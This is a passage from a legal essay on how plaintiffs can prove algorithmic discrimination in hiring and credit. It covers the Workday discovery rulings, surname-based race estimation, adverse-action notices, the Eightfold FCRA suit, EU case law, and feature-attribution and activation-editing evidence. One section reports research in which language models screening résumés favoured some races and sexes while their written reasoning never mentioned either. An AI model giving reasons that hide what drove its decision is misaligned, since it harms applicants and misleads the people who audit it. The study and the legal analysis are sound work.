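The privilege ruling would matter less if the plaintiffs could repeat the tests on the raw data. But Beeler also refused to make Workday produce its customers' applicant data, because the plaintiffs had not shown that Workday controlled it. Workday's contracts let it release a customer's data under a court order, but she held that this was not control because Workday had no legal right to obtain the data on demand. Federal courts in New York often ask instead whether a company can get the documents in practice, so the same request might have succeeded there.

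That leaves the customers. When the plaintiffs later subpoenaed some of them, several replied that the plaintiffs should ask Workday. Beeler encouraged everyone to work it out. Lin left the ruling in place on 24 June.

The plaintiffs won access to Workday's own EEO-1 reports, which count a company's staff by race, sex and type of job, and to its filings with the office that monitors federal contractors. Workday hires with the same tools it sells, so Beeler thought the documents could show what Workday knew about disparities. But EEO-1 reports don't count rejected applicants, so the plaintiffs can't calculate a selection rate from them. The contractor filings may be more useful if they include figures for applicants.

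These disputes were about privilege and control, not whether anyone could explain the software. A simple points system would have raised the same questions.

### When nobody recorded race

Many employers invite applicants to state their race and sex, but non-mortgage lenders generally may not ask for this information, under a ban dating from 1976 (Federal Reserve, 2003).

The standard method of estimating race from surnames and addresses, Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding, calculates

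P(r | s, g) = P(r | s) × P(g | r) / Σ [P(r′ | s) × P(g | r′)]

where r is a race, s a surname and g a neighbourhood. P(r | s) is the share of people with that surname who belong to that race, P(g | r) is the share of that race's national population who live in the neighbourhood, and the sum covers every race. Suppose a surname is half Black and half white, and a neighbourhood has 0.02% of the country's Black population and 0.005% of its white population. The probability that a resident with that surname is Black is then 0.010 / (0.010 + 0.0025), or 80%. The method assumes that among people of the same race, surnames have nothing to do with where they live.

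Errors in assigning race can make a disparity look smaller. In the earlier example, the model advanced 30% of 2,000 white applicants and 21% of 1,000 Black ones. Suppose an analyst assigns each applicant to the group they more likely belong to, mislabeling 300 Black applicants as white and 150 white applicants as Black. If the mistakes are unrelated to who advanced, the apparent rates are 28.7% for white applicants and 22.6% for Black applicants. The impact ratio rises from 0.70 to 0.79 and z falls from 5.2 to 3.4.

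But the mistakes may well be related to which applicants the model advanced. The Black applicants whom the method misses tend to live in mostly white neighbourhoods, and they may be better off than other Black applicants. If the model advanced 30% of them, but only 20% of the white applicants mislabelled as Black, the estimated ratio would be 0.57, which would exaggerate the disparity. Either side's expert can raise this objection. The best answer is to check the estimates against a sample of applicants who have stated their race.

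The *Mobley* plaintiffs seem to have given up this route. According to Maatman and colleagues, they said in their subpoenas that they did not need applicants' names, so Beeler treated their request to Workday for the names as moot. The plaintiffs now depend on whatever the employers recorded.

### Sending in fictitious applicants

Outsiders can test a system themselves without fighting over records. Civil rights groups have long sent matched pairs of people, alike except for race, to ask about the same flat. Kim and Eisler want to test algorithms the same way, using synthetic applicants, and to give the testers standing to sue.

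Their precedent is *Havens Realty Corp. v. Coleman* (1982). Sylvia Coleman, a Black tester, alleged that a landlord near Richmond, Virginia, told her it had no vacancies while offering flats to a white tester. Although she never intended to rent, the Supreme Court let her sue because the Fair Housing Act gives everyone a right to truthful information about available housing.

Kim and Eisler say that extending this approach to software "requires no change to substantive law", which seems too optimistic outside housing. Title VII has no matching right to truthful information about jobs, and appeals courts have disagreed about whether people who apply only as a test can sue under it. A synthetic applicant cannot be a plaintiff, so the organisation behind the test would need an injury of its own. In *FDA v. Alliance for Hippocratic Medicine* (2024), the Supreme Court said that an organisation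 cannot create one by spending money on research or advocacy. Test results are therefore safer as evidence for a real applicant than as the basis of the tester's own claim.

Testers have less reason to fear prosecution than they once did. In *Sandvig v. Barr* (2020), researchers wanted to test job sites for discrimination by creating false profiles, which the sites' terms of service prohibited. A federal judge in Washington held that breaking those terms would not by itself violate the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking. The Supreme Court also read the Act narrowly the next year in *Van Buren v. United States*. A site can still close testers' accounts or sue them for breach of contract.

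Matched tests also miss a good deal of disparate impact. The call-centre model that relied on the length of résumé file names passed 50% of white recruits and 30% of Black recruits. A matched test would have found nothing, because two applications with the same contents and file name would get the same score whatever the applicants' race. The disparity came from a difference between real applicants, which testers deliberately remove when they match applications.

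Detecting a small gap between groups takes many tests. If an employer interviews 30% of one group and 28% of another, a tester would need about 8,000 independent applications from each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Detecting a nine-point gap takes only about 360 from each. Matched pairs may reduce these numbers, but an employer would still notice thousands of applications for one job. Researchers who can query a model directly avoid this problem. They also measure the software alone, whereas an outside tester sees only the final decision, which a recruiter may have made.

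Kim and Eisler's other two reforms would produce better evidence. Employers, lenders and landlords that use algorithms would have to report results by protected group, in a report modelled on the EEO-1, and regulators would have a right to see aggregate results without the source code. Real selection rates would reveal the file-name disparity at once. But somebody would have to enact both duties, which is in tension with their view that the priority is "not new law".

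### The reasons a lender must give

In the United States, anyone a lender refuses has a right to a statement of the specific principal reasons, known as an adverse-action notice. Employers have no general duty to give such a statement to the people they reject.

The CFPB's official commentary, *Comment for 1002.9*, requires the reasons in the notice to accurately describe factors that the lender considered or scored, and the lender may not leave out a principal one. The lender must disclose a factor such as "age of automobile" even if the applicant cannot see how it relates to repaying a loan. But the lender doesn't have to explain how or why the factor counted against her, so it can write "length of residence" instead of "too short a period of residence". The commentary doesn't require a specific number of reasons, though it suggests that more than four are unlikely to help.

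A plaintiff can use a notice like that to start building a case. If the stated reason is length of residence, she can check public statistics on how often Black and white households move, and plead a disparity much as Louis did. If the stated reason is false, the lender has broken the law whether or not it discriminated, and she has some evidence of pretext.

The notice leaves out most of what an impact claim needs, including how much the factor mattered, where the cut-off was and how other applicants fared. What the applicant learns also depends on how the lender chooses the reasons. The commentary allows it to pick the factors on which she scored furthest below the average for applicants who barely passed, or furthest below the average for all applicants. Suppose she scored 8 points for length of residence and 10 for time in her job. If applicants who barely passed averaged 20 and 19, she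 fell 12 points short on residence and 9 on time in her job, so residence was her bigger weakness. If all applicants averaged 16 and 24, the gaps were 8 and 14, and time in her job was the bigger weakness. A lender can list both factors when there are only two, but when there are hundreds, the method may determine which ones she is told about.

Both methods assume that every factor has its own score. A complex model may have no such scores, so the lender needs an interpretability tool to generate reasons, and the notice is only as accurate as the tool.

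The CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022) told lenders that a model's complexity did not excuse them from explaining their decisions. *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023-03* (2023) warned them against ticking the nearest reason on the agency's sample form, and gave examples. If an algorithm refused someone because of her profession, "insufficient projected income" would probably not be an adequate explanation. A lender that cut a customer's credit limit because of where she shopped would probably need to give a more specific reason than "purchasing history". The CFPB withdrew both circulars in May 2025.

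Lenders have lost some useful examples, and borrowers have lost a sign that the agency cared about the problem, but the statutory duty and the commentary about actual reasons remain in force. A lender that cannot identify the principal reasons for a refusal therefore still cannot write a lawful notice. Opacity is usually only an obstacle to proving a violation, but in credit law it can be a violation in itself.

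### Eightfold and the Fair Credit Reporting Act

Job applicants are trying to get something similar from the Fair Credit Reporting Act of 1970. The Act regulates companies that compile reports on people for others to use in decisions about credit, insurance or employment. An employer that plans to reject someone because of such a report must first give her a copy, so that she can dispute mistakes.

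On 20 January 2026 two job-seekers, Erin Kistler and Sruti Bhaumik, sued Eightfold AI, which sells software for ranking candidates. Their *Class Action Complaint for Violations of the Fair Credit Reporting Act* also relies on California law. They allege that Eightfold gathers data from social media and other online sources and gives employers what amount to secret reports. Eightfold's customers include Microsoft and Chevron, according to Bloomberg Government's *Eightfold AI Sued Over ‘Hidden’ Reports on Job Applicants* (2026). Akin Gump's *AI Hiring Platform Faces FCRA Class Action Over Data Use* (2026) reports that the software allegedly labelled applicants with terms such as "team player" and "introvert" before anyone at the employer had read their applications.

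This theory is attractive because, as the National Law Review points out, the plaintiffs don't have to prove bias. They need to show that Eightfold produced consumer reports without following the required procedures, which doesn't require impact ratios. Damages for a wilful violation run from $100 to $1,000 per person, so a class of a million people could claim at least $100 million.

Eightfold denies the allegations and says it uses data that candidates chose to share or that its customers supplied. In April it asked the court to dismiss the suit. According to MLex's *Eightfold AI moves to dismiss US privacy case* (2026), it argues that the Act does not apply to software that analyses information consumers provide for an employer's internal use. The outcome is likely to depend on where the data came from and what Eightfold did with it. A company that only processes an employer's own application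 forms looks like a software supplier, but one that adds material from elsewhere and sells the resulting profile looks much more like a credit bureau. As of December 2026, the court does not appear to have ruled on the motion.

The plaintiffs no longer have the CFPB's support. In 2024 the agency issued a circular applying the Act to algorithmic scores used in hiring, but it withdrew that circular on the same day as its two circulars on credit. The case has also moved from state to federal court, where *TransUnion* may affect who has standing. People whose profiles Eightfold sent to an employer should have a stronger claim than people whose profiles it only stored.

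Winning would help with Kim and Eisler's first barrier, because applicants would learn that software had judged them. It would help less with the second, because a copy of an applicant's own report wouldn't show how older or Black applicants fared. The Act's separate right to see one's file excludes "risk scores or predictors", so an applicant who used it might get the data without the ranking.

### How European law treats opacity

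European courts have let opacity count against an employer since *Danfoss*, a Danish equal pay case of 1989. The company paid everyone in a grade the same basic wage but added individual supplements for things like flexibility and training, and staff could not tell how it had calculated them. Men's average pay was 6.85% higher than women's. The European Court of Justice held that if a pay system totally lacks transparency, and a woman shows that women's average pay is lower than men's across a relatively large number of employees, the employer has to prove that the system does not discriminate.

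*Meister* (2012) concerned a claimant who had no figures at all. Galina Meister, a Russian-born engineer in her forties, applied to a German software company that rejected her, advertised the job again and rejected her again, without an interview or a reason either time. The EU Court of Justice held that she had no right to learn whom the company had hired. But a national court could treat a refusal to disclose any information as one factor in presuming discrimination, along with others such as her evident qualifications. The German courts still ruled against her the following year. That suggests silence alone is weak evidence, and it should be, because many employers tell every rejected applicant nothing.

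In 2025 the Court dealt with a case in which a mobile phone company in Austria had refused a customer, CK, a contract worth €10 a month after an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet. Her score was good, according to *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025), so the refusal made little sense to her. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions, and an Austrian court had already found that Dun & Bradstreet failed to provide it.

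In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the CJEU held that the company must explain the procedure and principles it actually applied to the claimant's data, in a form she could understand. Sending her a complicated formula would not be enough, but telling her how different data would have changed the result might be. If the company thinks the explanation would reveal a trade secret, it must give the disputed information to an authority or court, which weighs the two sides' interests (MLex, *Individuals must get understandable information on credit-score workings, top EU court says*, 2025).

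This right goes further than an American adverse-action notice, because "length of residence" would hardly explain how the company used her data. It also covers automated decisions outside credit. But it entitles CK only to an explanation of her own result, so it would not give her the refusal rates for women or immigrants that she would need under *Danfoss*.

### Could an American court draw the same inference?

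Title VII already does much of what *Danfoss* did. Under both, if a worker shows a disparity but cannot say which part of an opaque system caused it, the employer has to justify the whole system. In the United States, this follows from the exception for inseparable processes and the employer's burden of persuasion at the second step. An American judge would not need to borrow from *Danfoss*, except perhaps in an age case, where the exception does not apply.

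An inference like the one in *Meister* would be a bigger change. The closest American rule is in the 1978 *Uniform Guidelines*. If an employer has not kept the required data on adverse impact, and a group is underrepresented in the job, federal enforcement agencies may infer that the selection process had an adverse impact. But the rule is for agencies, and the EEOC plans to rescind the Guidelines.

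Judges have their own sanctions for concealment. They can treat facts as proved against a party that disobeys a discovery order. They can also tell a jury to assume that lost electronic records were unfavourable to the party that lost them, if that party meant to keep them from the other side. Neither power helps against a company that hands over everything and truthfully says it cannot explain its model.

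Disparate treatment law may help applicants get the employer's reasons. Under *McDonnell Douglas v. Green* (1973), an applicant can raise a presumption of discrimination by showing that she belongs to a protected group, was qualified, and was rejected while the employer kept looking. The employer must then give a legitimate reason or lose the case. The Supreme Court said in *Texas Department of Community Affairs v. Burdine* (1981) that this reason must be "clear and reasonably specific".

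Suppose the employer answers that the software gave her 62 and that nobody scoring below 80 was interviewed. That answer is specific about what happened, but it doesn't identify what was wrong with her application. Some courts accept a manager's subjective impression of a candidate only if the manager can give the facts behind it, and a judge could also ask for the facts behind a score. The employer probably has the better argument, though, because it only has to state its reason at this stage, and a cut-off that applied to everyone is a reason.

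American judges also need the inference less than European judges do, because discovery can force a company to produce the kind of records that Meister had no right to see. The case for drawing the inference is strongest when discovery fails through no fault of the plaintiff, for example when a vendor says the records belong to its customers and the customers tell her to ask the vendor.

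## What interpretability tools can prove

If a plaintiff's expert can run the employer's model, the expert can count whom it selects, or change something in an application and run it again. These output tests work whether or not anyone can explain the model. An interpretability tool goes further by describing which inputs or internal features drove a result. How much that helps in court depends on whether the description is true of the model and which legal question it bears on.

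### Dividing a score between its inputs

The most common tools use feature attribution, which divides the gap between an applicant's score and some reference score among the model's inputs. Many of them, known as SHAP tools, use a formula that the mathematician Lloyd Shapley devised in 1953 for sharing a team's winnings among its members:

φᵢ = Σ [|S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

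Here φᵢ is the share of input i, and n is the number of inputs. The sum covers every set S of inputs that leaves out i, and |S| is the number of inputs in S. v(S) is the score when the inputs in S have the applicant's values and the rest have reference values. In effect, the tool switches the inputs to the applicant's values one at a time, in every possible order, and averages the change each input makes to the score.

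FinRegLab's *Explainability & Fairness in Machine Learning for Credit Underwriting* (2023) imagines a model in which late mortgage payments signal more risk when the mortgage is large. With invented scores, such a model might work like this:

| Late payments | Mortgage balance | Score |
|---|---|---|
| No | $50,000 | 700 |
| Yes | $50,000 | 660 |
| No | $200,000 | 690 |
| Yes | $200,000 | 600 |

An applicant with late payments and a $200,000 balance scores 600. The reference applicant, with neither, scores 700. There are only two possible orders, so the shares are:

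φ(late payments) = ½(660 − 700) + ½(600 − 690) = −65

φ(balance) = ½(690 − 700) + ½(600 − 660) = −35

The shares look more factual than they are because they add up to the missing 100 points. Late payments alone remove 40 points and the larger balance alone removes 10. The other 50 are lost only when the two occur together, and the formula splits them equally by convention.

The shares also depend on the reference applicant. If the reference applicant has late payments and a $50,000 balance, late payments get a share of zero and the balance gets −60. If the reference applicant has no late payments and a $200,000 balance, late payments get −90 and the balance gets zero. *Toward Understanding the Disagreement Problem in Neural Network Feature Attribution* (2024) warns that changing this baseline can make a relevant feature look irrelevant. A lender that uses attribution to write adverse-action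 notices could therefore change the main reason it gives by choosing a different reference applicant.

Most of these tools need only a sample of typical applicants and the ability to run the model, though some made for neural networks need access to the model's internals. Forty inputs can be combined in more than a trillion ways, so the software usually tries only a sample of the combinations, which adds some random error.

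### When race is not an input

How a tool fills in the inputs it has left out matters most in a proxy case. Suppose a model scores applicants only by neighbourhood, giving 700 to people from the north of a city and 600 to people from the south. Half the applicants are Black and half are white, and the south is home to 80% of the Black applicants and 20% of the white ones. An expert analyses the score of a Black applicant from the south and adds race to the list of inputs, although the model never receives it.

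The interventional method fills in a missing neighbourhood at random from all applicants. It attributes none of the 50-point gap between the applicant's score and the average of 650 to race, and all of it to neighbourhood. The conditional method fills in the neighbourhood from people of the same race. Black applicants average 620, so this method attributes −15 points to race and −35 to neighbourhood.

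Both calculations are correct. The interventional one measures what the model uses directly, while the conditional one also attributes some of the score to race because race predicts where people live. The defence would presumably prefer the first and the plaintiff the second, and a judge who heard only the results could reasonably think one expert had made a mistake. The plain averages would be more helpful because they show both the disparity and its source without a Shapley value. Black applicants average 620 and white applicants 680, and the gap disappears when the expert compares people from the same neighbourhood.

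### When the tools disagree

*The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022) tested six explanation methods on four datasets and eight predictive models. The methods often gave different explanations of the same prediction. Of the practitioners interviewed, 84% had encountered such disagreements in their daily work, and they seemed to have no principled way of resolving them.

*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) reports a median rank correlation below 0.5 between methods widely treated as interchangeable. A correlation of 1 would mean that two methods rank the inputs identically by importance, and 0 would mean that their rankings are unrelated. The paper also reports a theoretical result that no attribution method can have three desirable properties at once, including completeness, which requires the shares assigned to the inputs to add up to the whole gap between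 the model's output and a baseline output.

A cross-examiner could use those findings to seriously weaken an expert's evidence. But *Local Additive Feature Attribution* also points out that many of the methods calculate different quantities, so we should expect them to disagree. It is more worrying if one method ranks the inputs differently when run twice with the same settings. A judge could therefore have the experts agree in advance on the output they are explaining, the grouping of the inputs, the reference applicants and the way to fill in missing values. If their results still differed, that would be real evidence of unreliability.

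### Testing the tools on credit models

Explanations of complex models are hard to check because nobody has the correct explanation to compare them with. *Machine Learning Explainability & Fairness* (Blattner, Stark and colleagues, 2023) describes a partial solution. FinRegLab, a non-profit research centre, and researchers at Stanford's business school built four models for approving credit cards, ranging in complexity from a logistic regression with a few dozen inputs to a neural network with several hundred. The data came from a credit bureau's nationally representative sample for 2009 to 2017. Seven companies then applied their own commercial tools to the models, and the researchers applied some open-source ones.

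Each tool had to identify the inputs behind a rejection. The researchers then improved those inputs and checked whether the predicted risk of default fell more than when they improved inputs chosen at random or inputs closely correlated with the tool's picks. Some tools passed reliably, even on complex models. Others did no better than random choice, and improving the inputs they picked sometimes moved the predicted risk in an unexpected direction. The gap between good and bad tools was widest on the complex models. Many of the SHAP tools did well but some did not, so buying a well-known method did not guarantee good results.

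The good tools mostly agreed with one another once the researchers grouped similar inputs. For example, one tool might identify payments 30 days late as a factor and another might identify payments 60 days late, but both fall under late payment. This agreement is encouraging for adverse-action notices, which usually give broad reasons.

The researchers ran a similar test on disparities. When they gave both groups the same distribution of the inputs flagged by the best tools, the gap shrank substantially. So a good tool can help a plaintiff find out what is driving a disparity.

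These tests show that a tool does better than guessing, but not that it has found the most important inputs. The credit bureau had hidden the descriptions of some inputs, so the researchers could not check whether the results would produce accurate reasons on a notice. Each company ran its own product, so a lender's staff might get worse results with it. More generally, an explanation can be misleading if it comes from a party with an interest in the outcome.

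A plaintiff's expert can reduce these doubts by running the same comparison, with random and correlated inputs, on the defendant's model and reporting how the tool performed. Those results would be much better evidence than the tool's reputation.

### What would have changed the decision

A counterfactual explanation identifies a change to the application that would have reversed the decision. To find one, the expert needs the applicant's data and the ability to run the model, but not its code. If the lender in the earlier example approves people who score at least 650, the applicant would have got the loan with no late payments (a score of 690) or with a $50,000 balance (660).

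Both statements are true, and anyone with the model can check them, so they are easier to defend in court than Shapley values. But there are often many such changes, and whoever writes the explanation chooses among them. A lender that mentioned only the balance would leave out the more damaging factor. FinRegLab worries that borrowers told about a combination like this might pay down the mortgage and fall behind on other loans.

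Counterfactuals are most useful for proving what caused a decision. The name-swap tests described earlier are counterfactuals in which the expert chooses the change in advance.

An expert can also make the same change to every application. In the call-centre example, where the pass rates for white and Black recruits were 20 percentage points apart, the expert could rename every résumé file so that the names had the same length, then run the model again. If the gap shrank to two points, file names would account for the other 18. This would prove the proxy's role more clearly than any attribution score could. But the test only works if somebody already suspects the file names, and a good attribution tool can help identify them as a possible cause.

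### The reasons a language model writes

Many language models can write out their reasoning before they give an answer, and an employer may keep the text. A plaintiff needs only the logs to read it. The text is itself an output of the model and may omit factors that affected the decision, even though it looks like a manager's notes on a candidate.

In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) tested this on hiring decisions. They took 111 real résumés of IT workers, changed the names to suggest that each candidate was a Black or white man or woman, and asked models whether to interview them. The models included GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash, which are now old. Every prompt contained one of four warnings against discrimination.

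The warnings worked in simple tests, where the open-weight models showed racial gaps of less than two percentage points. The researchers then added realistic details, such as a company's name and a description of its culture from its careers page, or an instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates. Interview rates differed by up to 12 points, and the gaps consistently favoured Black candidates over white ones and women over men. Removing the phrases about diversity from Meta's description made little difference.

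Asking the models for written reasoning made the bias disappear in one setting, but it came back when the researchers told them to be highly selective. The researchers searched the biased models' reasoning for keywords and had GPT-4o review it, and neither check found any mention of race or sex. They then examined Claude 4 Sonnet in a setting where it selected Black and female candidates for interviews at rates 10 to 11 percentage points higher. Changing the demographic signal had changed the decision for 63 résumés, and the reasoning did not acknowledge race or sex for any of them.

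Some of those 63 decisions may have flipped by chance, but chance is unlikely to explain the whole gap. Karvonen and Marks suggest that written reasoning may be more faithful when a model needs the intermediate steps to solve a hard problem. Screening a résumé is easy by comparison, and a model can produce a plausible justification for either answer.

A rejected white applicant who sued over such a system might receive a note citing his limited experience with cloud software. *Burdine* requires an employer to give this kind of specific, legitimate reason. But if the same résumé reliably gets an interview with a Black-sounding name, his limited experience cannot be the whole explanation. The fact that the notes don't mention race should carry almost no weight against that result.

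A larger search might find a mention of race, which would change the analysis. If the 63 cases were independent, finding no mentions among them would still be consistent with a true rate of nearly 5%. A plaintiff with the logs of 100,000 rejections could reasonably search them for a few mentions.

### Looking inside the model

A language model turns the text it processes into long lists of numbers called activations. Researchers have found that a concept such as sex or race often corresponds to a direction in those numbers. For example, résumés that suggest a woman lie further along the direction for sex than résumés that suggest a man. Karvonen and Marks found each direction by averaging the activations for each group and subtracting one average from the other. They computed these averages from short invented scenarios, not from the résumés on which they later tested the result.

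They then edited the activations while the model was running:

v′ = v − (v · u − b)u

Here v is the list of activations, u is the direction for race or sex (scaled to length 1), and v · u measures how far along that direction v lies. The target b is halfway between the two groups' averages. If résumés that suggest a white applicant average 4 and those that suggest a Black applicant average 2, b is 3. The edit moves every résumé to 3, whether it started at 2.4 or 4.1, so applicants no longer differ in that direction.

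The edit cut the gaps in four open-weight models to below 2.5 percentage points, and usually below 1. It also worked when names were removed and the only clue to race was membership of a college alumni group. Before the edit, the models had favoured people linked to Howard and Morehouse, two historically Black institutions, over people linked to Georgetown and Emory. Although college also suggests prestige and region, the result is good evidence that the models were responding to race, because the researchers had built the race direction from separate data.

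Finding a race-related pattern inside a model does not prove that the model uses it to make decisions. A model may encode that a name sounds Black but give that no weight. If an expert edits the pattern and the decision changes, the pattern had some effect. A careful expert would also make a few random edits of the same size, to check whether any edit that large would change the scores.

The method has weaknesses that a defendant would exploit. A simpler version of the edit left the Gemma-3 models unable to give valid answers. Karvonen and Marks also describe work by Dang Nguyen and Chenhao Tan (2025), who removed race-related patterns from two smaller models. Bias fell by about half, but the results carried over poorly to prompts with a different layout. An expert would therefore need to test the employer's own prompts.

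Access to a model's internals is the bigger problem. Karvonen and Marks did not edit the commercial models. Outsiders, including employers that rent these models, normally cannot see the activations, so the evidence would have to come from the vendor.

### Matching the tools to the legal steps

| What a party wants to show | Feature attribution | Counterfactuals | Written reasoning | Internal features | Plain output test |
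|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which practice caused the disparity | Little use | Little use | May record which stage rejected someone | Little use | Best: compare pass rates at each stage |
| A proxy drives the disparity | Suggests inputs to test | Good for one suspected input | Unreliable | Good for a proxy spread across many inputs | Best once an expert suspects an input |
| The model is not job related | Can reveal an odd input | Can show that something trivial changes decisions | Can reveal factual mistakes | Can show whether a race-related feature improves predictions | Best: compare scores with later performance |
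| A fairer model exists | Poor guide | Little use | Little use | An edited model may qualify | Best: run both models on the same applicants |
| Someone intended to discriminate | Weak | Shows cause, not motive | Strong in the rare case that it mentions race | Weak unless someone knew | Shows cause, not motive |

Attribution could even hurt plaintiffs at the first step, if they rely on Title VII's exception for inseparable processes. An employer whose tool assigned 40% of the disparity to one input and 25% to another might argue that the parts are now separable, and that the plaintiff must say which one she is challenging. She could reasonably reply that a formula that divides a joint effect by convention has not separated anything. In the loan example, half of the applicant's lost points belonged to neither input alone. FinRegLab adds that current explanation techniques cannot directly identify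 individual interactions of this kind inside complex models.

Explaining a model is also a poor way to find a less discriminatory alternative. Blattner and colleagues tried dropping the few inputs that companies' tools identified as contributing most to the disparity. The models became significantly less accurate and hardly any fairer. Automated searches did much better, probably because they could adjust many inputs at once. So a plaintiff with a limited budget should spend it on training and comparing models, as earlier sections described, rather than on explaining the existing model.

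Internal editing is a possible exception, because the edited model is itself an alternative. But Karvonen and Marks checked the quality of their four edited models with MMLU, a general knowledge test, on which scores fell by 0.1 to 3.7 percentage points. They did not measure whether the edited models chose better or worse employees. To satisfy the third step, a plaintiff would need data on how well the people hired performed.

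An explanation can weaken the employer's business justification, as the file names did in the call-centre example, but it can also support it. Suppose the company discovers that long file names usually contain the job title, and that people who tailor their résumés to a job tend to stay longer. The pattern then makes some sense. Knowing this, the company could also ask applicants directly why they want the job, which might measure the same thing more fairly.

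### Getting the evidence admitted

A party would normally present any of this through an expert, whose testimony must satisfy Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence. The party must show that the testimony more likely than not rests on sufficient facts and applies reliable methods reliably. *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (Furman, 2026) confirms that the rule covers AI that an expert uses to reach a conclusion. Judge Jesse Furman chairs the committee, which drafts changes to the federal rules.

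In *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), the Supreme Court told judges to consider whether an expert's method is testable, how often it is wrong and whether specialists accept it. Comparing pass rates should meet that standard easily. Attribution is easier to challenge because its results depend on contestable settings and it has no established general error rate. An expert who had tested the tool on the defendant's model could answer these objections reasonably well. Internal editing is newer, but it produces a prediction that the other side can check, which should count in its favour.

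Courts are less likely to exclude doubtful expert evidence outright in a Title VII disparate impact claim than in many other cases, because a judge decides such claims without a jury. Judges sitting alone often admit such evidence and then give it little weight.

The rules are less clear about AI output that a party offers without an expert. The committee proposed a new Rule 707 that would apply Rule 702's standards to such output. Proskauer's *Machine Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules* reports that the committee voted 8–1 in May 2025 to publish the proposal, with the Justice Department dissenting, and that the public could comment until February 2026. In May 2026 the committee redrafted the rule but decided not to advance it. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated that no version could take effect for more than three years.

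As of December 2026, Rule 707 is not law. The committee planned an October 2026 symposium on whether it needed the rule, according to LCJ's *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee*. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes officials as "inching toward mothballing" the project.

The redraft's explanatory note deals with systems that nobody can explain. Under the note, a court "should in most cases find" that the party offering such a system's output has not shown the method to be reliable. The party could overcome this by having an expert describe the training and by producing evidence such as validation studies that show a low error rate. This is close to a compromise between Selmi and his opponents on business necessity, because opacity counts against the model but good evidence of accuracy can outweigh this. The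 note is only a draft about evidence, so it would not bind a court applying Title VII.

Such a rule would not stop a plaintiff from proving whom a model rejected, because those rejections are the conduct she is suing over, not an opinion she wants the court to believe. The rule might apply if the employer offered her low score as proof that she would have been a bad hire. The call-centre model's scores would be weak proof of that. The model was wrong about 828 of 2,000 recruits, or 41%, if a passing score is treated as a prediction that someone will stay and a failing score as a prediction that they will leave. A statistical link can be strong enough to support using a test across thousands of people and still be a very poor guide to what one of them will do.

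The law professor Jeffrey Bellin proposes a different solution in a forthcoming article, whose abstract is reproduced in *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem* (Solum, 2026). He argues that existing rules already handle experts who use AI, but not ordinary witnesses who repeat what a chatbot told them. To cover those witnesses, he would extend the hearsay rule to statements by AI. A recruiter could not then prove that a candidate was unsuitable simply by testifying that the software had found her so. Courts would also have to decide whether the written reasoning of an employer's software counts as the employer's statement, since a party's own statements are generally admissible against that party.

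### An internal feature that tracks race

Suppose the model from the earlier example, which advanced 30% of 2,000 white applicants and 21% of 1,000 Black applicants, is a language model that reads résumés and has no race field. An expert finds a direction in its internal activations that separates Black applicants from white ones. Setting every applicant to the midpoint along that direction changes the rates to 28% for white applicants and 25% for Black applicants. The gap shrinks from nine points to three, and the impact ratio rises from 0.70 to 0.89. Editing random directions has no such effect. Nobody at the employer or the vendor knew about this direction before the expert's report.

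The plaintiff's lawyer would call this disparate treatment, since the model estimates race and lowers people's scores because of it, as it might if race were an input.

The defence can reply that the expert chose the label "race" for the direction. The direction separates the two groups on average, but it may respond to a dialect, a neighbourhood or a type of college. A white applicant with the same résumé would get the same score, so changing only an applicant's race would not affect it. The formal view of racial classification in *Hernandez* also favours the defence.

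The expert can test what activates the feature by varying one part of the résumé at a time, and much should depend on the result. If the feature responds mainly to names, the defence's reply is weak, because a manager who threw away applications with Black-sounding names could hardly defend himself by pointing to a white applicant he had rejected by mistake. If the feature responds to previous jobs and college courses, it may carry information about the work as well as about race, and "proxy" is a fairer description than "classification".

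Even in the case of names, a plaintiff would probably lose a disparate treatment claim over decisions made before anyone knew of the feature, for lack of intent. FinRegLab similarly distinguishes a credit algorithm told to find the most predictive model from a developer who chooses an input as a stand-in for race, and suggests that disparate impact may be the more suitable framework for the algorithm.

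Under that framework, the finding is valuable because it ties six of the nine points to a feature inside the employer's model, and the employer then has to justify using that feature. The interpretability tool identifies the feature, but the decisive test compares how well the original and edited models predict job performance. If the edited model predicts it as well as the original, the plaintiff has a candidate for a less discriminatory alternative. If it predicts much worse, the employer can argue that the feature contains something relevant to the job.

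The employer's position changes once it has read the report. If it keeps the model unchanged for another six months, it can cite *Feeney* and say that it kept the model in spite of the feature, because the model predicts well. That defence fails if the report also showed that the edited model predicts equally well, although cost or a vendor's contract might still explain why the employer kept the original. If it has no such explanation, the applicants it rejected in those six months would have a serious claim of intentional discrimination, while those it rejected earlier would probably still have only an impact claim.

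Title VII allows compensatory and punitive damages for intentional discrimination, up to $300,000 per person at the largest employers, but not for disparate impact. Punitive damages require malice or reckless indifference to the applicant's rights, which is easier to argue when the employer has a report on file.

A cautious company might therefore decide not to look inside its model, or to look only through its lawyers, so that the results stay privileged as Workday's bias tests did. But a good tool could also help an employer identify a reasonable factor in an age claim, or help a lender give accurate reasons for a refusal. It could also help an employer that wants to fix its model but fears a suit from white applicants. After *Ricci*, an employer that takes race-conscious action to avoid disparate impact liability needs strong evidence that it would otherwise be liable, and a documented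 race feature that adds nothing to accuracy would be part of that evidence.

The edit looks relatively safe because it applies the same rule to everyone and does not use any applicant's recorded race. But the employer would be choosing it for its effect on racial groups, and no court seems to have decided whether Title VII's ban on adjusting scores by race would cover such an edit.

Often the vendor will know about the feature and the employer will not. Under ordinary agency law, a business is usually treated as knowing what its agent knows about the agent's work. If a vendor is its customers' agent, as Judge Lin held that Workday could be, an employer might be responsible for a finding it never saw. It is harder to say whether knowledge attributed this way could also prove intent, because in a large company the person who knows about the feature and the person who decides to keep the model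 may never have spoken.

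## Whether disparate impact law will remain available

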